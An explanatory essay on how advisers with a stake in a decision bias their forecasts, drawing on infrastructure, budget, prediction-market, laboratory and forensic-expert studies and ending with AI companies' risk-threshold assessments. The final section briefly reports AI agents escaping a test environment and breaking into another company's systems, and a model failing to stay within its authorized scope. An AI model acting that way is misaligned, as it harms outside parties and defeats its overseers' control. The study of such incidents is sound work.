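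Cost overruns are larger for rail than for roads, which could result from strategic bias or from the selection of projects with low estimates. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that a formula distributes most US highway money, so the promoters of a road have less reason to understate its cost than a city competing for a rail grant. But less competition also means less selection for low estimates, so roads would have smaller overruns even if all the estimates were honest.

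A researcher could try to separate the two explanations by asking new engineers to re-estimate the costs of both approved and rejected projects. If the original estimates in the five-line example were honest, the new ones would tend to be higher for the lines with the lowest original estimates and lower for those with the highest, with no difference on average. If the promoters of all five lines had understated the costs, the new estimates would be higher on average. The test would work only if the new engineers had no stake in the projects and didn't repeat the original engineers' mistakes.

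Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deliberate deception occurs, and selection can't explain why planners told Wachs that they had changed their numbers. We don't know how much of the average overrun comes from such changes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured costs but didn't measure whether the people behind an estimate wanted the project. They assumed so, which is reasonable for a promoter but less obviously true of every engineer.

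### Government agencies

A government that expects faster economic growth also expects more tax revenue. Suppose an agency forecasts growth of 3% a year when it really expects 2.5%. After five years, its forecast of the size of the economy is about 2.5% too high. If taxes take a constant share of the economy, its revenue forecast is too high by the same percentage. Krol points out in *Forecast bias of government agencies* that politicians may reward forecasters for optimistic numbers that let politicians avoid spending cuts or tax increases.

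*Explaining Bureaucratic Optimism* (Krause and Corder, 2007) compares economic forecasts by two US agencies from 1979 to 2003. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget, and the Social Security Administration (SSA) runs the public pension system. Krause and Corder expected the OMB's forecasts to be more optimistic than the SSA's because they thought staff at a less stable organization would care less about how a bad forecast would affect its reputation years later.

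The difference between stable and unstable agencies should grow with the forecast horizon. Suppose staff at a stable agency discount future embarrassment over a wrong forecast by 5% a year, and staff at an unstable one by 25%. If people will check a forecast in a year, the embarrassment keeps about 95% of its weight at the stable agency and 80% at the unstable one. If they will check it in five years, it keeps about 78% and 33%. Staff at both agencies have more reason to exaggerate about the distant future, but this incentive grows much faster at the unstable one.

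The results mostly fit this prediction. The OMB's long-term forecasts were more optimistic than the SSA's, and the gap widened at longer horizons. A general tendency towards optimism wouldn't obviously explain why the agencies differed. But with only two agencies, we can't tell whether the gap comes from stability or some other difference between them.

The OMB's forecasts are also conditional, because they normally assume that Congress will adopt the president's proposals. An official who sincerely believes that the president's tax plan will raise growth should forecast more growth, and the difference should widen as the plan takes effect. Wishful belief or loyalty to the president would produce much the same forecasts. Congress decides the budget. Krause and Corder inferred from the politics that the White House would prefer optimistic numbers.

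Other studies disagree about whether the OMB is too optimistic. Most tests for bias assume that forecasters dislike being too high exactly as much as being too low. Krol dropped this assumption and found a significant upward bias in the OMB's growth forecasts, according to the abstract quoted by the blogger himaginary (2014). Forecasts by the Congressional Budget Office, which works for Congress, and the Blue Chip consensus of private forecasters were too low. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Forecasts and the Budget* uses simpler measures of error to compare the same three forecasters from 1982 to 2007, and reports no significant pattern of optimism or pessimism in any of them.

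Differences in forecast horizon may explain some of this disagreement. Under the conventional assumption, Krol could reject the hypothesis that five-year forecasts were unbiased, but not the same hypothesis for two-year forecasts. Private forecasters were also biased, although they had no budget to defend.

The SSA's record complicates the contrast between a stable agency and an unstable one. Kashin, King and Soneji (2015), in *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts*, compared its forecasts with actual outcomes and found them roughly unbiased until 2000 and increasingly biased afterwards, mostly in the direction that made the pension trust funds look healthier than they were. Most of Krause and Corder's data come from the earlier period, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but whatever kept the SSA's forecasts accurate before 2000 evidently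 didn't keep them accurate later.

The euro area offers a sharper test because its rule that countries keep budget deficits below 3% of GDP made it clear which forecasts governments would want to avoid. Frankel and Schreger (2016) found that between 1999 and 2007 these governments consistently avoided forecasting deficits above that limit, even when larger deficits followed. Private forecasters were willing to predict deficits above 3%.

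This looks more like strategy than ordinary optimism, which should make all forecasts too rosy, whether or not they are near 3%. A finance ministry that expected a deficit of 3.4% could avoid trouble by forecasting 2.9%, since it controlled its own budget but not how the rest of the EU would respond to a breach. The forecast could also have been sincere, because governments partly decide their own deficits and 2.9% may have been a plan the ministry intended to carry out. However, this explanation is harder to believe because the plans did not work often enough.

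Chile has used independent forecasts since 2000, and its budget forecasts haven't been too optimistic, even in booms, according to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*. Canada also uses them, and its budget forecasts have been too pessimistic on average. We'd expect this if having a stake in the budget makes forecasters too optimistic, but governments that choose independent forecasters may be more cautious to begin with.

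### Company staff

Several companies have asked employees to bet on company plans in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. If a contract that pays $1 when a product launches on time trades at 80 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of an on-time launch at about 80%. Employees who think this is too high can profit by selling.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studies prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. Any Google employee could bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, using play money that earned raffle tickets. The prizes were worth about $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter. Ford asked selected staff to predict weekly car sales and whether focus groups would like proposed features. Koch, which makes fuels, chemicals and other basic materials, invited 58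 employees to predict mostly outside events, such as commodity prices and elections.

The markets at Google were too optimistic overall, while those at Koch were not. At Google, the optimism came mainly from bets on whether teams would finish projects on time. Prices in markets on product quality and demand showed no clear optimism, and prices in markets on outside news tended to be too pessimistic. So employees were too optimistic about the outcomes they controlled. They may have wanted to impress management, but people who honestly overrate their abilities would make the same mistake.

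In Ford's markets on new features, contracts priced below about 70 cents on the dollar paid out much less often than the prices implied, and features with lukewarm support among employees apparently never reached the target with focus groups. But predicting success always meant buying a contract, so traders who simply preferred buying to selling would also have pushed prices up.

In Google's prediction market, members of a project's team and their friends, who together made about 10% of trades, tended to bet on good outcomes. New employees were also more optimistic than others. Programmers, staff at the main offices in Mountain View and New York, and traders with a good record tended to bet against the market's errors. Cowgill and Zitzewitz report in one place that the team members and their friends earned lower returns, and in another that their trades were neither systematically profitable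 nor unprofitable. It's therefore unclear how much their optimism reduced their returns.

The project teams come closest to advisers with a stake in the decision. A team that fears cancellation has a reason to keep the price of a bet on an on-time launch high, especially since Google displayed the prices on its internal home page. Losing a few raffle tickets would do little to discourage this. But nobody asked the traders what they wanted management to do. Cowgill and Zitzewitz classified a bet as optimistic if it predicted something good for the company, so they measured optimism about results rather than preference for a particular decision.

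Much of the optimism doesn't look strategic. On days when Google's share price rose by 2%, contracts on good outcomes traded 3 to 4 percentage points higher than on an average day. Share-price gains from two days earlier made no difference, which suggests a passing mood rather than real news about the projects. An earlier study of the same markets, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), found strong correlations between the trades of people who sat within a few feet of each other, so employees may have picked up beliefs from their neighbors.

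The new employees may have misunderstood what a deadline meant. Most had come straight from university, and Google advised its teams to set goals that they would meet only about 65% of the time. A new employee who mistook these goals for predictions would bet too heavily on success for the first few quarters.

The optimism at Google faded during the period studied, 2005 to 2007, and had essentially disappeared by the end. Experienced traders bet against it, and unsuccessful traders tended to drop out. Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that employees had no obvious reason to stop wanting to impress management during those years, so learning explains most of the change better than strategy does. But project members could have kept exaggerating while better traders corrected the price. Ford changed the rules of its features market after about two weeks, too soon to tell whether its traders would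 also have learned.

Such forecasts can be hard to score because managers may act on them and change the outcome. In one Google prediction market, employees bet heavily that the company would fail to hire a senior manager for a new project, as it had for six quarters. An executive joked at a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Management then changed its plans for the job and filled it that quarter. An employee who had bet on another failure would have lost, even if her forecast was the reason management tried harder.

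## Experiments on advisers with a stake in the decision

Field researchers usually have to guess what an adviser believed and which decision she wanted. Experimenters can show the adviser the evidence, so they know what an honest report would be, and set the payoffs, so they know what she has to gain. They can also assign roles at random, which matters because people outside the laboratory may take a side based on what they already believe. For example, an official may become a hawk because she expects inflation.

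### Cheap talk in the laboratory

In a typical cheap-talk experiment, one participant (the sender) sees a number and sends a message about it to another (the receiver), who chooses an action without seeing the number. The receiver earns most if her action matches the number, and the sender earns most if the action is somewhat higher.

*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) reports experiments that tested Crawford and Sobel's theory of such games. Senders revealed more of what they knew than the theory allows even in its most informative equilibrium, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. But both sides earned about as much on average as the theory predicts.

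According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of experimental evidence supports the prediction that people convey less information as their interests diverge. The evidence gives little or no support to the prediction that senders will report only vague ranges. Senders tend to add an unstable amount to the true number instead.

A receiver can still learn a lot from an inflated number. Suppose the true number is a whole number from 1 to 5, and a sender always adds 1 but can't go above 5. She reports the five numbers as 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. A receiver who knows her habit can work out the true number exactly unless it's 4 or 5. Real receivers face some senders who add 2 and others who add nothing, so they can correct the reports only roughly.

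In theory, this correction should make senders exaggerate more, which should make receivers correct more, until the numbers carry no information. People may stop short of this because they reason only a step or two ahead. A naive sender tells the truth. A shrewder one expects the receiver to believe her and adds 1, and an even shrewder one expects a correction and adds 2. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, sorted Taiwanese participants into types like these after finding similar overcommunication. In a game with only three possible numbers, behavior came closer to the equilibrium, perhaps because participants found that game easier to think through.

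Senders may also be fairly truthful because they dislike lying, in which case experience needn't make professional advisers less honest. But if senders are fairly truthful only because they haven't thought the game through, an official with ten years on a committee should exaggerate more than a newcomer.

The experiments give some support to the method of the Federal Reserve studies. In theory, a hawk could withhold most of what she knows and still give forecasts that are not too high on average. In the laboratory, however, people with a reason to exaggerate do report numbers that are too high, so it makes sense to look for the same bias in real forecasts.

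### Demand forecasts and factory capacity

A manufacturer has a reason to overstate demand to its supplier, because it loses sales if the supplier builds too little capacity, while only the supplier pays for capacity that goes unused. *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (Özer, Zheng and Chen, 2011) turned this situation into a laboratory game. *Replication Report for “Trust in Forecast Information Sharing”* (Leider, Keppler and colleagues, 2023) repeated the version with costly capacity and very uncertain demand, in which the original effect was smallest. The replication had 44 participants at Michigan and 46 at Cornell.

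The manufacturer saw a private forecast between 100 and 400 units, and demand could turn out up to 75 units higher or lower. The supplier saw only the manufacturer's report. The supplier paid 60 experimental dollars for each unit of capacity and received 75 for each unit sold to the manufacturer, who resold it for 100. The manufacturer therefore earned 25 on every sale and lost nothing on idle capacity.

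Extra capacity never hurt the manufacturer, so in theory she would report whichever number produced the most capacity, regardless of her forecast, and the supplier should ignore the report. The experimenters also paired participants anonymously and at random in each of the 30 rounds, so nobody had a reputation to protect.

The reports gave suppliers useful information. When the private forecast was 100 units higher, the average report was 72 units higher at Cornell and 75 at Michigan. When the report was 100 units higher, suppliers built 61 more units of capacity at Cornell and 59 at Michigan. Together, these effects mean that 100 extra units of expected demand led to about 44 extra units of capacity at both sites. Theory predicts no extra capacity, and complete honesty and trust would give 100 units.

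The table applies the average relationships at Cornell to three forecasts. The last two columns show what would maximize a supplier's expected profit. A unit of capacity that costs 60 and sells for 75 is worth building only if the chance of selling it is at least 80%, so the supplier should build 45 fewer units than the forecast he believes.

| Private forecast | Average report | Capacity built | Best capacity if the supplier believed the report | Best capacity if he knew the forecast |
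|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 216 | 178 | 171 | 105 |
| 250 | 287 | 222 | 242 | 205 |
| 350 | 359 | 265 | 314 | 305 |

When their forecast was 250 units, manufacturers overstated demand by about 37 units, or 15%. Suppliers corrected for a little over half of that. At Michigan the overstatement was about 26 units. Manufacturers exaggerated most when their forecasts were low and hardly at all when they were high, presumably because both sides knew that no forecast could exceed 400.

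Distrust alone doesn't explain how suppliers responded to the reports. When the forecast was 150, they built slightly more than would have been best for a supplier who believed the report. Even without an adviser, people facing this kind of problem tend to choose quantities too close to average demand. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Information Sharing in China–U.S. Supply Chains*, Özer, Zheng and Ren found this tendency among both Chinese and American participants. This tendency could account for part of the weak response to reports.

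The original version of this treatment had only eight participants, who played 100 rounds. In the first 30 rounds, their reports followed their forecasts about as closely as in the replications, but the participants seem to have exaggerated more. The published figures make sense if they measure forecasts and reports as differences from average demand. In that case, a manufacturer with an average forecast overstated it by about 63 units, roughly twice as much as in the replications. With so few participants, this difference may reflect who happened to take part.

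Özer, Zheng and Chen attribute the informative reports to suppliers' trust and manufacturers' trustworthiness. The replication confirms that the reports were informative but doesn't test why, and limited reasoning could produce much the same behavior.

### When the client prefers another adviser

In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017) designed a game that shows what happens when an adviser loses influence, which neither kind of game above does. In each round, a client who wants to find a coin in either a black or a white urn first chooses which of two advisers to follow. Both advisers then see a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The share of black squares is the chance that the coin is in the black urn. Each adviser names an urn and gives a confidence level from 1 to 5. The client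 opens the urn that the chosen adviser named, and everyone sees whether it holds the coin.

About 120 people played the adviser in the main experiment, while a computer played the client and the rival adviser. The computer client divided 10 points of influence between the advisers and followed the one with more. Suppose an adviser has 4 points, her rival has 6, and the rival names the right urn with a confidence of 2. If she also names it with a confidence of 2, the points don't change and the client keeps ignoring her. With a confidence of 5, she rises to about 5.8 points and the client follows her next time. But if both had been wrong, she would have dropped to 0.4 points. Advisers therefore have to take risks to catch up when they are behind, but can protect a lead by being cautious.

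Participants usually claimed more confidence than the evidence justified, and they overstated it slightly more when the client was ignoring them. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. In the best-fitting model, the coefficient for being chosen was about a tenth the size of the one for general overconfidence. About a third of participants instead became bolder when the client chose them. This response was somewhat more common among people who worry about how others judge them.

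Advisers were most overconfident when they had recently done better than their rival but the client still ignored them. The same pattern appeared when real people played all three roles, with 32 advisers and 16 clients, though Hertz and colleagues don't report a significant effect of being ignored on its own in that version. Zaatri, Aderka and Hertz (2022), in *Blend in or stand out*, repeated the computer version online with 65 people and again found that advisers toned down their confidence when chosen. The effect was again small, and it was weaker among socially anxious participants.

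This experiment is probably the closest to a regional president losing her vote, but advisers weren't ignored at random, because the client's choice depended on the advice so far. The experimenters also sometimes weakened one adviser's evidence to make the client more likely to switch. When the squares are split almost evenly, an honest adviser reports a confidence of 1, so she can overstate her confidence but not understate it. She is also more likely to be wrong and lose the client. Weak evidence could therefore produce some of the link between being ignored and overconfidence, although it doesn't easily explain why overconfidence peaked among advisers with a better record than their rival.

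The advisers also had no reason to prefer one urn. Some earned a bonus if the client chose them often enough, and the rest received fixed pay, so the game tests whether people want to be listened to. A non-voting president with the same motive would forecast too much inflation when her evidence suggested it would rise and too little when her evidence suggested it would fall, whichever interest rate she wanted. This pattern looks more like Tillmann's finding that non-voters overreacted to news than like his finding about hawks and doves.

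Advisers behave differently when they have no rival. In *Do we advise as one likes?*, Luo, Zhang and Pan (2025) asked people to advise a partner on whether property prices were too high or too low. The advisers gave their views twice. Before the second round, they saw the partner's opinions, which a computer had generated so that half contradicted the adviser's first answer. Advisers moved towards the partner's opinion, even in a second study that paid them for accuracy. In later studies, they learned to give whatever kind of advice the partner tended to accept.

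Prendergast's theory predicts this conformity, though the accuracy payments suggest that it doesn't depend on the boss controlling the adviser's pay. An adviser who wants influence may therefore exaggerate or agree, depending on which seems more likely to win the listener over. A Federal Reserve president without a vote would not necessarily exaggerate.

### Experts hired by one side

Advisers in these games were mostly students and online workers with little at stake. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to read the same four case files and assess how dangerous the sex offenders in them were. Some experts believed the prosecution had hired them, and others believed the defense had. In real cases, a judge or jury makes the decision, so the experts are advisers.

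The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that the researchers recruited 118 experienced experts by offering a two-day workshop in exchange for paid consulting work. Each expert met a lawyer who was part of the experiment. Only four realized they were being deceived, and the researchers discarded those four experts' data, according to the blog post *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has* (2013).

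The experts used two standard instruments. The PCL-R is a checklist of psychopathic traits, some of which call for judgment, such as whether the offender is superficially charming. The Static-99R mostly adds up recorded facts, such as age and past convictions. Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defense, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, then at the largest difference a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

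| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert does | Judges personality and behavior | Counts mostly recorded facts |
| Difference between the two sides | About 3 points higher for the prosecution in the three main cases | Smaller, and statistically significant in only one of four cases |

The PCL-R gap comes from Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, which says that scores of 30 or more are usually considered dangerous. In the fourth case, the offender scored so low that there was little room for a difference. According to the blog post, in more than a quarter of all possible pairings of a prosecution expert with a defense expert, the scores were over 6 points apart in the expected direction. Ordinary disagreement between experts would produce some gaps that large, so the difference in averages is better evidence of bias.

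Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training for field reliability challenges* attributes the larger effect on the PCL-R to its reliance on clinical judgment. Two experts counting an offender's convictions should get the same number, but they can honestly disagree about how charming he is. An expert may give her side the benefit of the doubt on each item that requires judgment, without noticing. Deliberate bias would also be greater on the PCL-R, because a false count of convictions is easy to expose. The difference between the instruments therefore doesn't show whether the experts were sincere.

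Some evidence suggests that the experts were unaware of their bias. After the study, the researchers showed them how their scores compared. When asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, the experts typically named people unlike themselves, according to Pacific Standard. Public employees, for example, suspected private practitioners. People who had knowingly shaded their scores might give the same answer, but experts could plausibly shade scores without knowing it. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, a recent study of credibility assessments, suggests that an expert may start to feel part of a team and give too much weight to evidence that fits the team's case.

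The experiment shows that working for a side changes scores, but it doesn't separate the effects of money, loyalty and the lawyer's description of the cases. The lawyer hinted at future work for both sides, so the experts had a financial reason to please him. He also gave each side's experts different background information. When acting as a prosecutor, he said that the offenders he brought to trial were more likely than other sex offenders to reoffend. An expert who believed him might honestly have read an ambiguous file more harshly.

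Stricter scoring may only move the bias to another part of the assessment. A Static-99R score means little until the expert compares it with a reference group or converts it into a chance of reoffending, and she can choose among several ways to do this. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 evaluators in which these choices differed according to the side the evaluators worked for. The evaluators were not randomly assigned to sides, so the difference may arise because evaluators with different habits attract different clients.

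Experts also choose which side to work for. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Most would accept work on such cases from either side or the court, but 18 would work for the defense and not the prosecution. None would work for the prosecution and not the defense. Those 18 supported the death penalty much less than the psychologists who would work for anyone, averaging 2.0 on a nine-point scale compared with 3.3. In a real courtroom, some of the gap between opposing experts therefore exists before either side hires them, much as Federal Reserve presidents differ before they gain or lose a vote.

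### Reputation and repeated dealings

The experiments are fairly strong evidence that a stake in the decision can distort an adviser's report. In the capacity game, the experimenters knew what number an honest manufacturer would report and could measure how much manufacturers added to it. The groups of forensic experts differed only in the lawyer's role and what he told them. Unlike the FOMC studies, neither experiment relies on inferring afterwards what an adviser believed.

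The amount of distortion is harder to predict among professionals who deal with the same people for years. In the capacity game, a supplier couldn't tell whether a manufacturer had misled him before. A manufacturer who dealt regularly with the same supplier would risk losing his trust, so we might expect her to exaggerate less. But the forensic experts were professionals with reputations, and the prospect of more work gave them a reason to lean towards the lawyer's side. A reputation for accuracy restrains an adviser only if the people she wants to impress value accuracy more than support.

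Quick feedback isn't necessarily enough to stop advisers from overstating their confidence either. In the urn game, everyone saw the result after each round and the client kept track of it, yet advisers went on overstating, perhaps because they had little money at stake. FOMC officials have far more to lose from a bad forecast, but they wait months to learn the outcome.

None of these experiments varies whether the same person has a vote. A researcher could do this with a small committee that chooses a number. Each member would see her own evidence and be paid more for either a high number or a low one, and a draw before each round would decide who could vote. The researcher could then compare each member's reports with and without a vote, knowing that member's evidence and incentive. Keeping the same committee for many rounds would also show whether members learn to discount reports from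 colleagues who have exaggerated.

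## Who forecasts and who decides in AI companies

Before an AI company releases a powerful model, some of its employees test the model and estimate how much harm it could do. Executives then decide whether to release it, so the employees are advisers, much like a Federal Reserve president without a vote.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published rules for such decisions in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The rules rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which an AI model's developer must add safeguards or hold back. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches one if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A rule-out is a developer's finding that a model has not reached a threshold.

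### Who holds which role

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, in-house experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues look for weak points in the draft, and outside experts usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

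At OpenAI, staff compile test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | In-house experts | Staff who test the model, then the Safety Advisory Group |
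| Who advises on what to do | The same experts, with comments from colleagues and usually outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who holds the decision right | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone he designates |
| Who else can intervene | The board and the trust must approve a report that leans heavily on the risk other companies already create | The board can reverse a decision |

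Google DeepMind gives the equivalent role to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve the company's response when tests suggest that a model is nearing a threshold.

OpenAI's arrangements may be changing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026. The first version of the framework assigned risk forecasting to a Preparedness team, which OpenAI expected to report regularly to the advisory group. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded that team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said only that the company's safety determinations "may be reviewed"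 with the advisory group, so the group may not see all of them.

Votes on the FOMC rotate on a schedule that nobody on the committee controls. At OpenAI, by contrast, the leaders who receive the advisory group's recommendations also appoint its members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the leaders may renew. The leaders can also decide without the group, so it can't block a release by stalling.

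The advisers may still have a lot of real authority, since a chief executive can't personally repeat months of testing. The temptation to exaggerate is probably greater for an adviser with moderate influence, such as a safety researcher whose report reaches the executives alongside a sales forecast and news of a rival's launch.

### Which assessments are forecasts

A model's score of 40 out of 50 on a set of hacking problems is a measurement, but the decision also depends on several judgments, most of which are forecasts.

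One forecast that AI companies make is whether a model still in training will cross a capability threshold. OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached its highest level, Critical, or that it forecasts will reach it. It made such a forecast for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company first judged that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking, then concluded in September, after more tests, that it had. The warning was justified, but one success is little evidence of how reliable the forecasters are.

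Such forecasts can be rough. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold scale-up of the model. In a 2024 review of how well it had followed the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it couldn't predict this margin with confidence using its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

Assessors also have to estimate how much more a determined user could get out of the model. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound, because better tools or further tuning may reveal abilities that the testers missed. In the same 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. It thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much of the model's ability.

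The number of tries an assessor assumes an attacker will make can greatly change a risk forecast. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in one try out of five. If the tries are independent, it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. An assessor who wants the model released can assume that an attacker gives up after the first failure, and one who wants a delay can assume ten tries. Both could defend their assumptions without misreporting a test result.

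The hardest forecast is how likely serious harm is. For each type of threat, Anthropic's experts assess the risk that remains after safeguards. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from weapons such as biological ones, and from loss of control over a model. These estimates are hard to check against outcomes. If each release carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, ten releases will pass without one about 90% of the time, compared with 99% if the chance is 0.1%. So ten releases without a catastrophe wouldn't show whether an assessor's estimate of 0.1% was ten times too low.

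These forecasts are also conditional on particular safeguards and a particular kind of release. If the executives hold a model back after a frightening forecast, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right, so a false alarm could be mistaken for a warning that prevented a disaster.

The blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered misalignment risk only from models that already existed. He would have liked projections for future models too. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend or would object to.

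### Why the incentive is strongest near a threshold

Raising an inflation forecast by a tenth of a point slightly strengthens the case for higher interest rates, whatever the starting number. When a decision uses a threshold, an adviser's incentive to misreport depends on where her estimate falls relative to it. Suppose a company holds a model back if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the model has crossed the line. An assessor who wants the model released and believes the chance is 12% can get her way by reporting 9%. If she believes it is 2%, she has no reason to misreport. If she believes it is 60%, she would have to understate it by at least 50 percentage points, and her colleagues would probably notice.

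A small change in an estimate can determine whether a model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds. A model crosses this threshold if AI takes over enough research to double the rate of AI progress, or if Anthropic expects this to happen. Suppose that more computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold improvement in a normal year. Doubling the rate would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement. If the staff estimate that this year's improvement was 75-fold, the model falls short. But if they decide that a normal year brings an eightfold improvement, doubling requires only 64-fold, and the model crosses the threshold. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a normal year's improvement is eightfold or ninefold.

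The staff must also judge whether AI plausibly caused much of the speed-up. By August 2026 Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). This suggests that future estimates may fall close to the threshold, although the threshold measures something slightly different from the speed of one company's research.

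The incentive also depends on what happens when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development of a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Its current policy commits it to delay mainly when it is clearly ahead of its competitors. If a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic must also get an outside review if it heavily redacts the public Risk Report. An Anthropic employee who wants to avoid delay therefore has less reason to understate a model's abilities than under the original promise.

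How a company treats doubt also affects its advisers' incentives. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that it had, because the company couldn't rule it out. An adviser who wants a delay then only has to keep the question open, without arguing that the model is dangerous. One who wants a release may have to sound more certain than she is.

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of its research threshold, but it acknowledged that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Several months later, models were doing so well on its clearest tests that the tests no longer registered improvements. Relying more on subjective judgment may allow more bias, as it did when the forensic experts judged personality.

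Anthropic had reduced the stakes of that rule-out in advance. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to write a detailed case on the risks from misaligned models. But when it launched the previous model, it had already promised sabotage risk reports for all clearly more capable models. Because a report was due either way, an assessor had less to gain by keeping the estimate below the threshold.

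A company can also change the threshold, which can change the result without anyone biasing an estimate. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make them. Since May 2026 it has covered only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August Risk Report said that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant help, but concluded that they don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic said the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about. That may be true, but a model that might well have crossed the old threshold is now below the new one.

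Thezvi expects AI companies to change a threshold or find a way around it when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. If assessors expect the same, they have less reason to argue about whether a model crosses a threshold and more reason to influence how dangerous it seems overall.

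If assessors shade their estimates to keep AI models below a threshold, those estimates might cluster just under it, much as euro-area governments kept their deficit forecasts below 3%. But a researcher would need many numerical estimates to detect this pattern, and a simple finding that a model hasn't crossed the threshold doesn't show how close the assessors thought it was.

### Incentives to overstate and understate risk

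An employee who thinks the company is moving too fast can slow it down by overstating what a model can do. But employees may also have joined the safety team because they worry about AI, so that team's estimates could be higher than the product team's even if both teams are sincere.

Someone who wants a model released may understate the risk. He may have spent a year building the model or hold shares in the company. If he has $2 million in shares and thinks a delay would cut their value by 3%, releasing the model on time is worth $60,000 to him.

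Owning shares doesn't always give an employee a reason to favor release. If the release adds a 10% chance of an accident that would cut the share price by 30%, the expected loss is also 3%. A shareholder who believes these numbers has nothing to gain by hiding the risk. But the same optimistic employee estimates the chance of an accident, and he may sincerely think it is 1%.

A high danger rating can even help to sell a model. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, it was also announcing that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems, which might attract buyers of security software. This incentive would push danger ratings up, but only while the company could still sell the model.

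Employees may also try to guess what their leaders want. Members of OpenAI's advisory group depend on those leaders for reappointment. Under the framework, their recommendations should be as "targeted and non-disruptive" as possible while still dealing with the risk. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the allegation is right, an employee who wants to please her superiors would lean towards a rule-out.

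Leaders don't always want a low estimate of risk. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then slowed some of its work and strengthened its safeguards. An employee who adjusted her forecasts to suit the leadership might have understated risk in June and overstated it in September. Such a reversal would suggest that she was conforming rather than acting on a firm preference for delay or release.

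### Assessments that went against commercial interests

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In September it shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Two months later OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

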